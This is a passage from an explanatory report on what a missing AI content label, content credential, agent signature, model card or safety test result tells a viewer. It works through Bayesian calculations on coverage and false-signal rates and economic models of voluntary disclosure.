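# When a missing AI safety label carries no information

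## What are these signals, and why might one be missing?

AI companies, online platforms and website operators use signals to tell people where something came from or how safe it is. A signal can be a label on a photo, a cryptographic signature on a web request, a document about an AI model or a published test result. Only some companies and users take part in each scheme, so people regularly come across items with no signal and have to decide what, if anything, its absence means. This report uses "silence" to mean the absence of a signal where a user might have looked for one.

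Someone scrolling through Instagram sees a photograph of a flooded street. Nearby posts carry the label "AI info", which Instagram's owner, Meta, puts on content it identifies as AI-generated. Because the photograph has no label, the viewer may conclude that a camera took it. Meta's rules give that conclusion little support. Meta applies the label when its systems detect a machine-readable mark that an AI tool left in the file, or when the person posting declares the use of AI. It may require that declaration for photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not for images. If the mark shows that AI modified a photo rather than created it, the post shows no label, and the viewer has to open its Options menu to find out. Meta also warns that "not all AI content contains the information needed to identify it".

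### Four signals

The AI label on an Instagram post usually depends on marks left by the software that made the image. These can be of two kinds, provenance metadata and watermarks. Provenance metadata is signed information, stored with the file, about how it was made. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls such a record a Content Credential. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains that the record for a new AI image gives the time of creation, the name of the tool and a code for the type of source. A digital signature covers the record, so any later tampering can be detected. A watermark is part of the content itself. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), a Microsoft study, describes how an encoder changes the image or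 sound too slightly for people to notice and how a decoder recovers the pattern later, even after some editing. Google's SynthID works this way. The platform's software looks for these marks and turns them into a label, which the viewer uses to decide whether to believe the post or share it.

Agent signatures identify AI agents to the websites they visit. An agent that searches, fills in forms or shops for someone sends requests to a site much as a browser does, and its operator can sign those requests with a private key. The site, or the firewall in front of it, checks the signature against a public key. Meunier and Major (2026), who are drafting the standard for the Internet Engineering Task Force in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, expect sites to use the verified identity to log, slow down, admit or block an agent. OpenAI, in *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*,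 encourages sites to let its signed browser through the sign-in and checkout pages, where an unrecognised agent might well be blocked.

A model card is a developer's public document on a model's uses, limits and test results. For the most capable models, it is often called a system card. According to Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, developers publish these documents so that researchers, policymakers and others can inspect the evidence. A platform's safety team can also use them to choose a tool and decide how far to rely on it. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, together with a model card containing evaluation details. Until then, platforms had relied on a very small number of opaque classifiers whose makers were reluctant to be the first to publish such details. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026)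 argue in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the card gives platforms what they need to use such a system as effectively as possible.

Published test results often appear in a model card, but they deserve separate treatment because a developer can publish a card and leave a test out. Outside graders also use these results. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the tests of eight developers to show policymakers and customers how seriously each company looks for dangerous abilities. Its entry for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 records that Anthropic ran its final tests on the version it released, but ran no evaluations for chemical risk. Campsie and colleagues add that developers often test different things, or run the same benchmark with different versions and settings, so one company's result may have no counterpart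 at another.

### Disclosure labels and assurance labels

An "AI info" label is a disclosure label, which marks a property that people may be wary of. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) measured that wariness in two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, either unlabeled or with one of several labels. Every label lowered belief in the post. A plain "AI-generated" label had a modest effect on belief, 0.14 standard deviations in the first experiment, and barely changed whether people said they would share the post or comment on it. Since all the images were misleading, the experiments cannot separate distrust of AI from correct suspicion of falsehood. However, the paper also cites earlier work on news headlines in which an AI label reduced perceived accuracy for both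 true and false stories.

An assurance label marks a property that people want, such as a verified origin or a published safety test. A missing label means opposite things for the two kinds. If every scheme worked perfectly, a photo with no AI label would have been made without AI, which is good news, but a photo with no camera credential would have come from something other than a camera, which is bad news. A missing safety test would also be bad news.

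C2PA's standard serves both purposes. One field in a Content Credential uses different codes for media created by an AI model, photographs enhanced with generative AI, and human edits. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions*, a credential can also show that a picture came from a C2PA-enabled camera. If the file showing the flooded street has no credential, the missing AI mark is evidence that it came from a camera, but the missing camera mark is evidence against that. Which evidence is stronger depends on how many AI tools and how many cameras add credentials, and a viewer is unlikely to know either.

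Microsoft researchers first prototyped the technology to certify authentic news media, and it was later used to disclose AI content. Young and colleagues expect attention to return to certifying authentic media as more cameras ship with built-in credentials. They warn that people may then discredit authentic media that has no provenance record.

An agent signature is both an assurance and a disclosure. It assures a site that the request comes from whoever holds the key, but it also discloses that the visitor is a machine, and some sites would rather turn machines away. Model cards and test results are assurance labels because readers want developers to publish them, although the contents may be unwelcome. Each of these signals is evidence only about its own subject. Leibowicz (2024) points out in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* that content made with AI isn't necessarily misleading and content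 made without it isn't necessarily accurate. Meunier and Major similarly stress that a valid signature proves control of a key but doesn't show whether the agent is benign.

### Five causes of a missing signal

The simplest explanation for the unlabeled photograph is that someone took it with a phone, without AI, and had nothing to disclose. Likewise, a person who opens a web page in an ordinary browser has no agent to identify. But what needs to be disclosed depends on a scheme's rules, which can change. In 2024, as Leibowicz recounts, Meta's label "Made with AI" appeared on photos whose owners had used an AI tool only for small changes such as extending a background. After complaints, Meta renamed the label "AI info" and suggested that it would take the amount of AI editing into account. Under Meta's present rules, the same photo would show no label on the post.

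A signal may also be missing because the sender does not take part in the scheme. C2PA (2025) describes its credentials as opt-in, and some AI tools never mark what they produce. People who want to deceive can pick such tools, but senders often have innocent reasons for not taking part. Most cameras in use predate the standard, so most genuine photographs have no camera credential. Meunier and Major let each client choose whether to sign its requests, and they design for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. A sender outside the scheme attaches no signal to anything it sends, good or bad, so a missing signal on any one item is uninformative.

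A signal can also be missing because the sender withholds it, leaving out information that they have and could easily publish. When Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025, it published no system card. It claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*. A few months earlier, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and published one only some weeks later. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the omission as an apparent breach of promises to the US government and at international summits. Individuals withhold information too. Instagram relies on creators to add its "AI-generated profile" label when the person shown does not exist. It announced that creators who fail to do so will lose reach in recommendations, according to Outlook Business'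 *Instagram’s New AI Rule* (2026).

Sometimes the sender attaches a signal and it gets lost on the way. A Content Credential contains a cryptographic hash of the file, and any change to the file breaks the match. Social media platforms often change files, for instance by reducing a picture's resolution, and C2PA concedes that platforms without support for its standard routinely remove or corrupt credentials in the process. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the credential in an online repository and put a watermark in the picture that leads back to the copy. This helps only if someone has set up the repository and the receiving service looks there. People can also strip marks on purpose, and Young and colleagues count removal among the main attacks on every method they studied. Agent signatures travel in the headers of a web request, and a proxy server between the agent and the site can drop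 them. OpenAI therefore advises site operators who find its browser blocked to check that their proxies preserve the three headers involved.

Finally, the signal may arrive intact but the receiving service may not show it. Meta's AI tools mark images with a code in a metadata field from an older standard for press photographs. In a March 2026 audit by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, Instagram recognised some of these images as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. IPTC, the news-industry body that maintains the standard, reviewed the audit and inferred that those three platforms were not reading the field. Pinterest read the credentials in OpenAI's images but not the more complex ones in Google's. The audit also found that the device used for the upload affected whether a label appeared. An earlier Indicator audit, in October 2025, found that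 Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own AI tools.

These causes can coincide. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings, with a caption that placed them in Haifa. The video drew more than 700,000 views. In *AI-Generated Video During the Israel-Iran Conflict*, the Oversight Board reviewed Meta's decision to leave it up without a label. The poster had not disclosed the use of AI, and Meta's systems could add the label automatically only to still images, so a mark from the tool that made the video would not have triggered one.

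To viewers of the Haifa video, the missing label looked the same as it would have beside real footage. A phone photo, the output of a tool that never marks anything, an undeclared fake, a file that lost its credential in an upload and a marked file on a platform that ignores the mark all appear as the same unlabeled post. A website operator who receives an unsigned request has the same problem, as does a customer who finds no safety results for a model, since the developer may have run no tests or may have kept the results private. Taking a missing label as reassurance would lead viewers to accept the Haifa video, while taking it as a warning would lead them to reject genuine images. The Oversight Board notes that during the 2026 crises in Venezuela and Iran, people were already claiming that authentic content was fabricated. Labels on neighbouring posts may add to the confusion by changing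 how much viewers trust the unlabeled ones.

### Adoption and coverage

Adoption and coverage both measure how widespread a signal is. Adoption is the share of senders, whether companies, creators or agents, that take part in a scheme. Coverage is the share of items meant to carry a signal that still show it when the user sees them. Public announcements tend to report adoption, which is the less useful measure. For example, C2PA has more than 300 members, including Meta, which sits on its steering committee. Yet Indicator found in March 2026 that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai service.

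The reasons a signal is missing affect adoption and coverage differently. When senders stay out of a scheme, both fall. When a signal is withheld, lost on the way or not displayed, coverage falls but adoption may not. An item with nothing to disclose affects neither, because nobody meant it to carry a signal. Coverage also depends on where the user is looking. One batch of Meta AI images, for example, had some coverage on Instagram and none on LinkedIn. Coverage can exceed adoption if the few senders who take part produce most of the items.

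A request from an AI agent may lack a signature even when the agent's developer has begun signing requests. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* reports that the company has begun to sign requests from its AI agents, but that some agents don't use the protocol and the others don't sign every request. A site that rejected every unsigned request bearing the name Google-Agent would therefore block genuine agents as well as impostors. Google advises site operators to keep checking IP addresses while it extends the signatures.

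## How much does a missing label say at a given level of coverage?

A site operator who receives an unsigned request in the name of Google-Agent needs three numbers to judge it: how common impostors are, how often Google's real agents leave a request unsigned, and how often an impostor produces a valid signature. Someone judging an unlabeled photograph needs the equivalent three. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence, combines them in the same way for a photo label, a signature or a safety certificate.

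### The formula

Take a batch of items and let p be the share meant to carry the signal. For an AI label these are the AI-made images, and for an agent signature they are the genuine requests. At coverage c, the ones that end up silent make up p × (1 − c) of the batch. Among all other items, a share f, the false-signal rate, carries the signal through error or fraud. The rest of them, (1 − p) × (1 − f) of the batch, are rightly silent. Dividing p × (1 − c) by (1 − p) × (1 − f) gives the odds that a silent item belongs to the group meant to carry the signal:

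odds given silence = p/(1 − p) × (1 − c)/(1 − f)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 30% chance means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The prior odds, before anyone looks for a signal, are p/(1 − p). Silence multiplies them by (1 − c)/(1 − f). If coverage c is higher than the false-signal rate f, this fraction is below 1 and silence lowers the odds. If c is lower than f, silence raises them, and if the two are equal, silence is uninformative.

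Physicians use this formula to interpret negative test results, with c as the test's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and 1 − f as its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Sikkens, Beekman and colleagues (2016) call the fraction the negative likelihood ratio in *How Much Overtesting Is Needed to Safely Exclude a Diagnosis?* Another medical paper, *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, points out that this ratio does not depend on how common the disease is. Similarly, c and f describe a labeling scheme, while p describes the feed in which someone encounters the label, so the same scheme can justify different conclusions on two feeds.

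Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, used this reasoning against the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. If there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, that is some evidence that no bear has visited, because a bear would probably have left tracks. Stephens then imagines a friend at the cabin who covers up every track. Clear snow is now equally likely with or without a bear, so it is no evidence. Similarly, if a platform strips Content Credentials from every upload, they will be missing from AI images and camera photographs alike, so their absence is no evidence of which kind an image is. Stephens adds that someone who never checks the snow learns nothing from not having seen tracks. The same is true of someone who never opens Instagram's Options menu and so hasn't seen the note about AI editing inside it.

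### An unlabeled image

Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 images on a feed are AI-made and that no real photograph carries an AI label. At 30% coverage, 210 of the AI images have no label, and neither do the 700 real photographs, so an unlabeled image has a 23% chance of being AI-made. That is not much lower than the 30% chance a viewer could assume without any labels. The chance falls to 12% at 67% coverage, 4% at 90%, and 0.4% at 99%.

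When f is zero, cutting the odds k-fold takes coverage of 1 − 1/k. Coverage of 50% halves the odds, 90% cuts them tenfold, and 99% cuts them a hundredfold. Most of the benefit therefore comes at high coverage, where going from 98% to 99% halves the odds just as going from 0% to 50% does. A platform that has gone from labeling none of its AI images to labeling a third of them has made a lot of progress, but its viewers can still infer very little from a missing label.

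When coverage is low, a missing label is weak evidence, even if a label that appears is strong evidence. If a platform labels 2% of AI images and never labels a real one, a label proves that an image is AI-generated, but a missing label lowers the odds that it is by only 2%. *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the general point that if how strong the evidence would be if it appeared stays the same, the update from its absence shrinks to zero as the chance of its appearing does. The motto that Stephens criticised is therefore nearly right for a new scheme that few companies have joined.

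The reduction in odds worth acting on is partly a matter of convention. The medical review *Clinical classification in low back pain* counts a negative finding as useful for ruling out a disorder only if it at least halves the odds. By that standard, the absence of an AI label with no false positives becomes useful at 50% coverage. But halving the odds can still leave a lot of doubt. On a feed where 60% of images are AI-made, even 90% coverage leaves a 13% chance that an unlabeled image is AI-made, compared with 4% on the feed above. If AI images become more common, coverage has to rise for a missing label to stay as reassuring.

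### An unsigned request

An assurance label is meant for sound items, so a missing one is evidence that an item is unsound. The strength of that evidence depends on coverage. Suppose that 5% of the requests using the name Google-Agent, or 50 in every 1,000, come from impostors, who cannot sign them because they do not have Google's key. If Google signed 5% of its own requests, about 900 of them would arrive unsigned along with the 50 from impostors, and impostors would still account for about 5% of unsigned requests. Their share would rise to 10% if Google signed 50% of its requests, 34% if it signed 90% and 84% if it signed 99%.

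At 90% coverage, then, most unsigned requests are still genuine. A site that blocked them all would turn away 95 genuine requests to stop 50 false ones. A missing signature raises the odds that a request is false tenfold, as the 1 − 1/k rule implies, but only from 1:19 to 10:19. False requests become the majority of unsigned requests when coverage passes about 95%, because fewer than 50 genuine requests then arrive without a signature.

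The same 90% coverage supports a fairly firm conclusion about the unlabeled image, which has a 96% chance of being real, but no firm conclusion about the unsigned request. The missing label confirms what was already likely about the image, whereas the missing signature would have to overturn what was already likely about the request. When sound items greatly outnumber unsound ones, even a small proportion of sound items that have lost their signal will outnumber the unsound ones. The same arithmetic applies to cameras that sign their photographs and developers that publish safety tests. Where nearly everyone is honest, an assurance label must be almost universal before its absence is good grounds for suspicion.

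### False signals

Both examples set f to zero, which is reasonable for a cryptographic signature but less so for a watermark. A watermark detector measures how closely content matches a pattern derived from a secret key and flags anything that scores above a threshold. Its makers set the threshold so that it should flag only a small share of unwatermarked content, often 1%. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested nine watermarking schemes, six for text and three for images, with 1,000 keys each, and found that the actual share can be far higher.

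They identify two causes. Many schemes guarantee the 1% rate only as an average over all possible keys, but a provider picks one key and uses it on everything. If 90% of keys never flagged human writing and the rest flagged 10% of it, the average would be 1%, but a provider using one of the bad keys would flag 10%. Other schemes avoid this problem by setting the threshold on a sample of ordinary content, but the guarantee can then fail on different content. Dao and colleagues set the threshold for SynthID's text detector on ordinary web text and then ran it on unwatermarked Python code. Every key exceeded the intended rate, and the average key flagged over a third of the code. They worked from Google's published description and could not confirm that Google uses the same detector.

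A false-signal rate of a third makes a label much less reliable, but has less effect on what a missing label tells us. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 code files are AI-written and that 90% of those trigger the detector. Without false signals, 4% of the unflagged files would be AI-written. With them, 6% would be. But the detector would also flag 233 human-written files alongside the 270 AI-written ones, so nearly half of all flags would be wrong. A missing label is still informative here because coverage is far above a third. If coverage were only 30%, perhaps because most of the AI-written code came from tools with no watermark, human code would trigger the detector slightly more often than AI code. An unflagged file would then be slightly more likely to be AI-written than a file picked at random.

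Dao and colleagues show that providers can fix the schemes that guarantee an average rate by requiring much stronger evidence, with a cutoff of 0.0025% for a target of 1%. No key then exceeded the target by much. The stricter cutoff barely reduced detection in images and long passages, but reduced it more in short passages, which contain less evidence of a watermark. In short texts, a provider can lower f only by giving up some coverage. The fix does not work for detectors like SynthID's, which rely on a sample of ordinary content.

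### Warnings on only some items

The closest published analysis of partial labeling concerns warnings on false news. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) models a reader who sees a headline and has beliefs about how likely it is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it, and how likely they are to be wrong when they do. Only headlines that the checkers judge false receive a warning, so the reader cannot tell whether a headline without a warning passed the check or was never checked.

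These beliefs determine c and f. Coverage, c, is the chance of a check multiplied by the chance that the checkers are right, and the false-signal rate, f, is the chance of a check multiplied by the chance that they are wrong. As long as fact-checkers are right more often than not, c is larger than f, and a headline with no warning becomes more believable. If the reader thinks that checkers examine 10% of headlines and err on 5% of those, a missing warning lowers the odds of falsehood by about 9%. If the reader thinks they examine half, with the same error rate, it lowers the odds by 46%. David Rand, who co-wrote the paper, told MIT News that trusting unmarked stories more "is actually perfectly rational".

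Pennycook and colleagues then let the checkers also mark the true headlines they have verified. A headline with no mark has not been checked, and because true and false headlines are equally likely to be checked, it gains no credibility. This is the c = f case again, this time produced by adding a second kind of mark.

The same reasoning applies to pictures that may carry either an AI mark or a camera credential. Finding neither multiplies the odds that a picture is AI-made by the share of AI images without a mark divided by the share of real photographs without a credential. If 90% of AI images carried a mark and 10% of real photographs carried a credential, finding neither would make those odds nine times lower. If both shares were 50%, it would leave the odds unchanged, and if credentials were more common than AI marks, it would raise them. Wider use of camera credentials therefore makes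 photographs without them less trustworthy, although it helps people trust the photographs that have them.

Pennycook and colleagues estimate from the effect sizes in their experiments that warnings will increase average belief in false headlines if fewer than a third of those headlines carry one. Readers who updated their beliefs by Bayes' theorem would instead believe false headlines less on average. If half of 1,000 headlines are false and 30% of the false ones carry accurate warnings, these readers' belief in an unmarked headline should rise from 50% to 59%, but their belief in a marked one should drop to zero, so their average belief in the false headlines falls to 41%. The estimated increase occurs because actual readers largely disregard the warnings they see but are still reassured when a headline has none. Pennycook and colleagues also allow that this reassurance may be weaker if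 people believe that most headlines are unchecked, which would put the break-even point below a third.

Labels can leave even well-calibrated readers worse off by making them less careful. Danenberg and Fudenberg (2024), in *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)*, model a platform whose users want to share true stories but have to spend effort to recognise false ones. In one version, the platform flags some false stories and no true ones. Users know what share of stories on the platform is true, and they choose how carefully to look. For any given mix of stories, their attention is proportional to the share of false stories left unflagged, so they scrutinise unflagged stories less when the platform flags more of the false ones.

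Flagging a small share of false stories can lead users to miss more of them. Suppose that without flags, users would spot 80 of every 100 false stories and miss 20. If the platform flags 10 of the 100, users become less careful and spot only 72% of the other 90, so they miss 25. If it flags 40, they miss 31. The number missed falls back to 20 only when the platform flags 75. Danenberg and Fudenberg conclude that a platform may do better to check nothing than to check a small share of stories. They contrast this with an earlier model by Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, in which a regulator always prefers some censorship to none.

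The 80 in this example is invented, and the result depends on it being high. In Danenberg and Fudenberg's equations, flagging a few more stories backfires this way only when users catch more than half of the unflagged false ones on their own. People who can rarely spot a good AI-generated image lose less when labels make them less vigilant, so the case against sparse labeling is weaker for images than for implausible news stories.

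### When deceivers opt out

The examples so far assume that coverage is the same for every AI image, but it probably varies, because people who use AI to deceive have the strongest reason to avoid a label.

Suppose that of 1,000 posts, 700 are real, 270 are harmless AI content and 30 are deceptive AI content. Labels appear on 268 of the harmless AI posts and 2 of the deceptive ones, so overall coverage is 90%. As in the image example, the share of AI content falls from 30% among all posts to 4% among unlabeled posts. But the viewer is mainly concerned about deception, and a missing label slightly raises the chance that a post is deceptive, from 3.0% to 3.8% (28 of the 730 unlabeled posts).

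The formula gives the same result if the question is about deception rather than AI. Labels cover 2 of the 30 deceptive posts, so c is 7%. They also appear on 268 of the remaining 970 posts, so f is 28%. Those 268 labels correctly identify AI content, but they are false alarms if read as warnings of deception. Because f is higher than c, a missing label multiplies the odds of deception by 1.29. At least 9 of the 30 deceptive posts would need labels before a missing label lowered those odds. If coverage were 90% for both kinds of AI content, the deceptive share of unlabeled posts would be 0.4%, about a ninth of the current share.

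A labeled post in this example is safer, with a 0.7% chance of being deceptive. Viewers who distrust labeled posts and trust unlabeled ones would therefore be trusting the riskier group. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) argues against visible AI labels, warning that they can stigmatize honest creative work and create "false confidence in unmarked content". The deceptive share of unlabeled posts also rises with the amount of labeled, harmless AI content. If 600 of the 1,000 posts were harmless and labeled, and 30 were deceptive and unlabeled, that share would be 7.5%.

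This problem cannot be detected from an overall coverage figure, since 90% coverage is equally compatible with a deceptive share of 0.4% and one of 3.8%. An auditor who makes test images with mainstream AI tools and uploads them unaltered measures coverage for people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. To find out whether a missing label is reassuring, the auditor would also have to test what a deceiver would do, such as using a tool that adds no marks or stripping the marks before uploading.

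### Why there is no single threshold

It would be convenient to have one level of coverage above which a missing label means something. The formula rules this out, because the answer also depends on the base rate, the false-signal rate and the cost of a mistake. Suppose that wrongly suspecting a sound item costs W and that accepting an unsound one costs L. Suspecting an item is worthwhile when the odds that it is unsound are greater than W/L. For an assurance label that unsound items never carry, this gives the coverage needed before suspicion of every unlabeled item is justified:

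| Share of items that are unsound | Accepting an unsound item is ten times as costly | Both mistakes cost the same | Wrongly suspecting a sound item is ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 47% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20% | Any level, even zero | 75% | 97.5% |

In the cell marked "any level", unsound items are common and harmful enough that a careful user should be suspicious before any labels exist. In every other cell, false signals raise the coverage needed for a missing label to justify suspicion. If half of all unsound items obtained the signal, the 95% in the middle of the table would become 97%.

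The harm from a wrong suspicion varies more than the other quantities because it depends on who is suspicious and what they do about it. A reader who doubts a genuine photograph and checks a second source loses a minute. An editor who rejects it may lose the story, and a court that excludes it may decide a case wrongly. Dao and colleagues give accusations of academic misconduct and the misidentification of authentic media as examples where a false alarm is so harmful that a detector's claimed 1% error rate has to be accurate. Mail providers and browsers that penalise a missing signal face the same choice for millions of senders, many of whom have done nothing wrong.

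A missing label is reliable enough to act on only when the base rate is below some threshold, as an example from medicine shows. Sikkens and colleagues study how doctors rule out pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. A quick triage procedure detects 98.8% of cases, and patients it clears go home without a scan. The procedure wrongly flags nearly two thirds of patients without a clot, but a negative result is still strong evidence because it misses so few cases. To keep missed clots to 1% of the patients it clears, no more than 24% of those tested can have a clot. If 40% of them do, about 2% of the cleared patients will have one. If the procedure detected 98% of cases instead of 98.8%, the highest tolerable base rate would fall from 24% to about 16%.

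To meet the same 1% limit on AI images among unlabeled ones, a feed would need 81% coverage if 5% of its images were AI-made, and about 98% if 30% were. These figures are only as accurate as the estimates behind them. Sikkens and colleagues took their accuracy figures from a large study of real patients, and when they simulated its sampling error, the nominal 1% risk of a missed clot had a 95% interval of 0.2% to 2.1%. Someone looking at an unlabeled photograph on a social feed has to guess both the share of images that are AI-made and the coverage.

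## Why do senders stay silent if silence should look bad?

A label's coverage depends partly on other people's choices, which a viewer has to guess. Photographers decide whether to buy a camera that adds credentials, operators decide whether to sign an agent's requests, and developers decide whether to publish a test result. Around 1980, several economists concluded that nearly all senders would disclose if their audience knew they had a choice. If people treat silence as bad news, any sender with better than the worst news gains by disclosing it, so only the worst stay silent. Economists call this unraveling. If it held for AI signals, an item without a signal would be among the worst of its kind, and nobody would need a law to make senders disclose.

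### The unraveling argument

Suppose a product comes in five equally common quality levels, from 1 to 5. Each seller knows its product's level and can either prove it or say nothing, and buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. If every seller is silent, buyers expect the average, 3, so sellers at levels 4 and 5 gain by proving their level. The remaining silent sellers then average 2, so sellers at level 3 gain by disclosing too. That leaves levels 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so sellers at level 2 also disclose. Only sellers at level 1 stay silent, and buyers correctly expect level 1 from any silent seller.

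The process cannot stop any earlier, because the best seller in a mixed group of silent sellers is always better than the group's average. Buyers therefore undervalue that seller, who can fix this by disclosing.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart reached this result in 1980 in a paper on takeover bids. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, extended it to a seller with no competitors. In Grossman's example, the seller offers boxes that hold up to 100 apples and may label them vaguely but not falsely. Buyers who read "at least six apples" conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven. They assume that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. In this model, laws that require disclosure add nothing to laws against lying.

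Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. Because the salesman can always show everything, he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer thinking worse of the product than the full data would. The buyer's estimates are therefore never too low. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, so they can't be too high either, and the buyer ends up with the correct estimate every time. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", meaning that the buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld.

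The argument assumes that buyers can verify what sellers disclose, that disclosure costs little or nothing, that buyers know the seller holds the information, and that buyers are sceptical enough to see what silence implies. Markets often fail to meet at least one of these assumptions. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, point out that many restaurants did not post their hygiene grades until they had to, many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well, and many grocery foods carried no nutritional information before it became compulsory.

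### When disclosure is costly

Suppose proving a product's quality costs the seller 0.6 of a level. Sellers at levels 4 and 5 still disclose. So does the seller at level 3, who keeps 2.4 after the cost, more than the 2 that buyers would pay if that seller stayed silent. Once level 3 discloses, a silent seller gets 1.5. The seller at level 2 would keep only 1.4 by disclosing, so the unraveling stops with levels 1 and 2 silent.

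Verrecchia (1983) built this friction into a model of company managers and investors. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a Stanford course on the subject, gives the condition for where the process stops. If x is quality, c is the cost and T is the lowest quality that anyone discloses, then

T − c = average of x among senders with x below T

The left side is what the sender at the threshold keeps after paying to disclose, and the right side is what buyers pay a silent sender. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average below T is T/2, so T = 2c. At a cost of 0.1, the bottom fifth of senders stay silent and buyers value them at 0.1. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody discloses, so buyers learn nothing about quality from silence.

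Senders can stay silent because the information is expensive to produce and verify, or because letting competitors see it would hurt them. Smith cites studies of companies that redacted contracts they had to file with the US securities regulator, and of managers who refused to give amounts, locations or dates on calls with investors. If a company's good news would also encourage its competitors or attract new ones, the company has most to lose by publishing when the news is best, so a silent company may be doing well.

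Disclosure costs also give senders a shared interest in silence. If buyers estimate correctly on average, the average price is the same whether or not anyone discloses, so sellers as a group don't recover what they spend on disclosure. In the example with a cost of 0.1, four fifths of sellers pay it and the average price stays at 0.5. Smith notes that a firm would prefer to commit in advance to never disclosing.

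Jin and colleagues list further reasons from the economic literature. A seller with good news today may keep quiet because it fears having to explain its silence later, when the news is bad. A drug company may say nothing about possible health risks because it fears lawsuits. Some sellers avoid collecting data on their own products so that nobody can ask them to publish it.

### When the sender may have nothing to show

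Milgrom saw that his result depended on the buyer being able to check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested but did not develop a model in which the buyer cannot tell how much data the salesman has. Dye (1985) took up a problem of this kind in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, which examines why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without helping a competitor. In Dye's model, which Jung and Kwon developed further in 1988, some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them.

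A simple version shows how much protection this gives. Quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. A sender holds evidence of it with probability q, and reveals the evidence if that beats silence. Let T be the value that receivers put on silence. Two groups are then silent:

- senders with no evidence, a share 1 − q of the total, whose average quality is 1/2
- senders who hide evidence of a quality below T, a share qT of the total, whose average quality is T/2

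The value of silence has to equal the average quality of the two groups together:

T = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + qT × T/2] / [(1 − q) + qT]

Solving for T gives s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − q. The share of all senders who stay silent is s, and the share of silent senders who are hiding something is 1 − s.

| Chance that a sender holds evidence (q) | Value of silence | Senders who are silent | Silent senders who are hiding evidence |
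|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% | 99% |

If half of all senders hold evidence, receivers value a silent sender at 0.41, only slightly below the average of 0.5. If 90% do, most silent senders are hiding something, but receivers still value one with a quality of 0.05 at 0.24. The value of silence falls slowly as the share of senders without evidence shrinks, because it depends on the square root of that share. Cutting the share from 10% to 1% reduces the value of silence by a factor of only about 2.6.

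Smith notes that the model also covers managers who are informed but cannot credibly pass their information on. A photographer whose platform strips the credential from every upload is in the same position as one whose camera never added it. Both make silence look less suspicious when it comes from people who could show where an image came from but would rather not. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit in which only 61% of test uploads with standard marks of AI origin received a label. If every camera added a credential and credentials reached viewers at that rate, q would be 0.61 and silence would be worth 0.38.

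The model also limits how suspicious a receiver can reasonably be. Smith cites a 2011 result by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that no other rule for choosing what to disclose would make silence worth less than T. When half of all senders hold evidence, a receiver who values silence at 0.2 is therefore too harsh, whatever disclosure rule the senders follow. In the model, the share of senders who disclose depends on q and not on their average quality. An industry that publishes less than another may have equally good products, and its members may be less likely to have anything to publish.

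Smith suggests that cost is the more likely explanation when a sender clearly has the information, and doubt when outsiders cannot tell. The distinction matters because the same change can have opposite effects in the two cases. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) find that making a company's shares easier to trade leads managers to disclose more when disclosure is costly, but may lead them to disclose less when investors doubt whether the manager knows anything.

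Neither friction explains why some senders publish bad news, as company managers often do. Smith cites an analysis in which models of voluntary disclosure could not explain how often this happens. The models assume that a manager cares only about today's share price, but Smith suggests that managers may also want a reputation for openness or fear being sued for delay.

### When receivers are not sceptical

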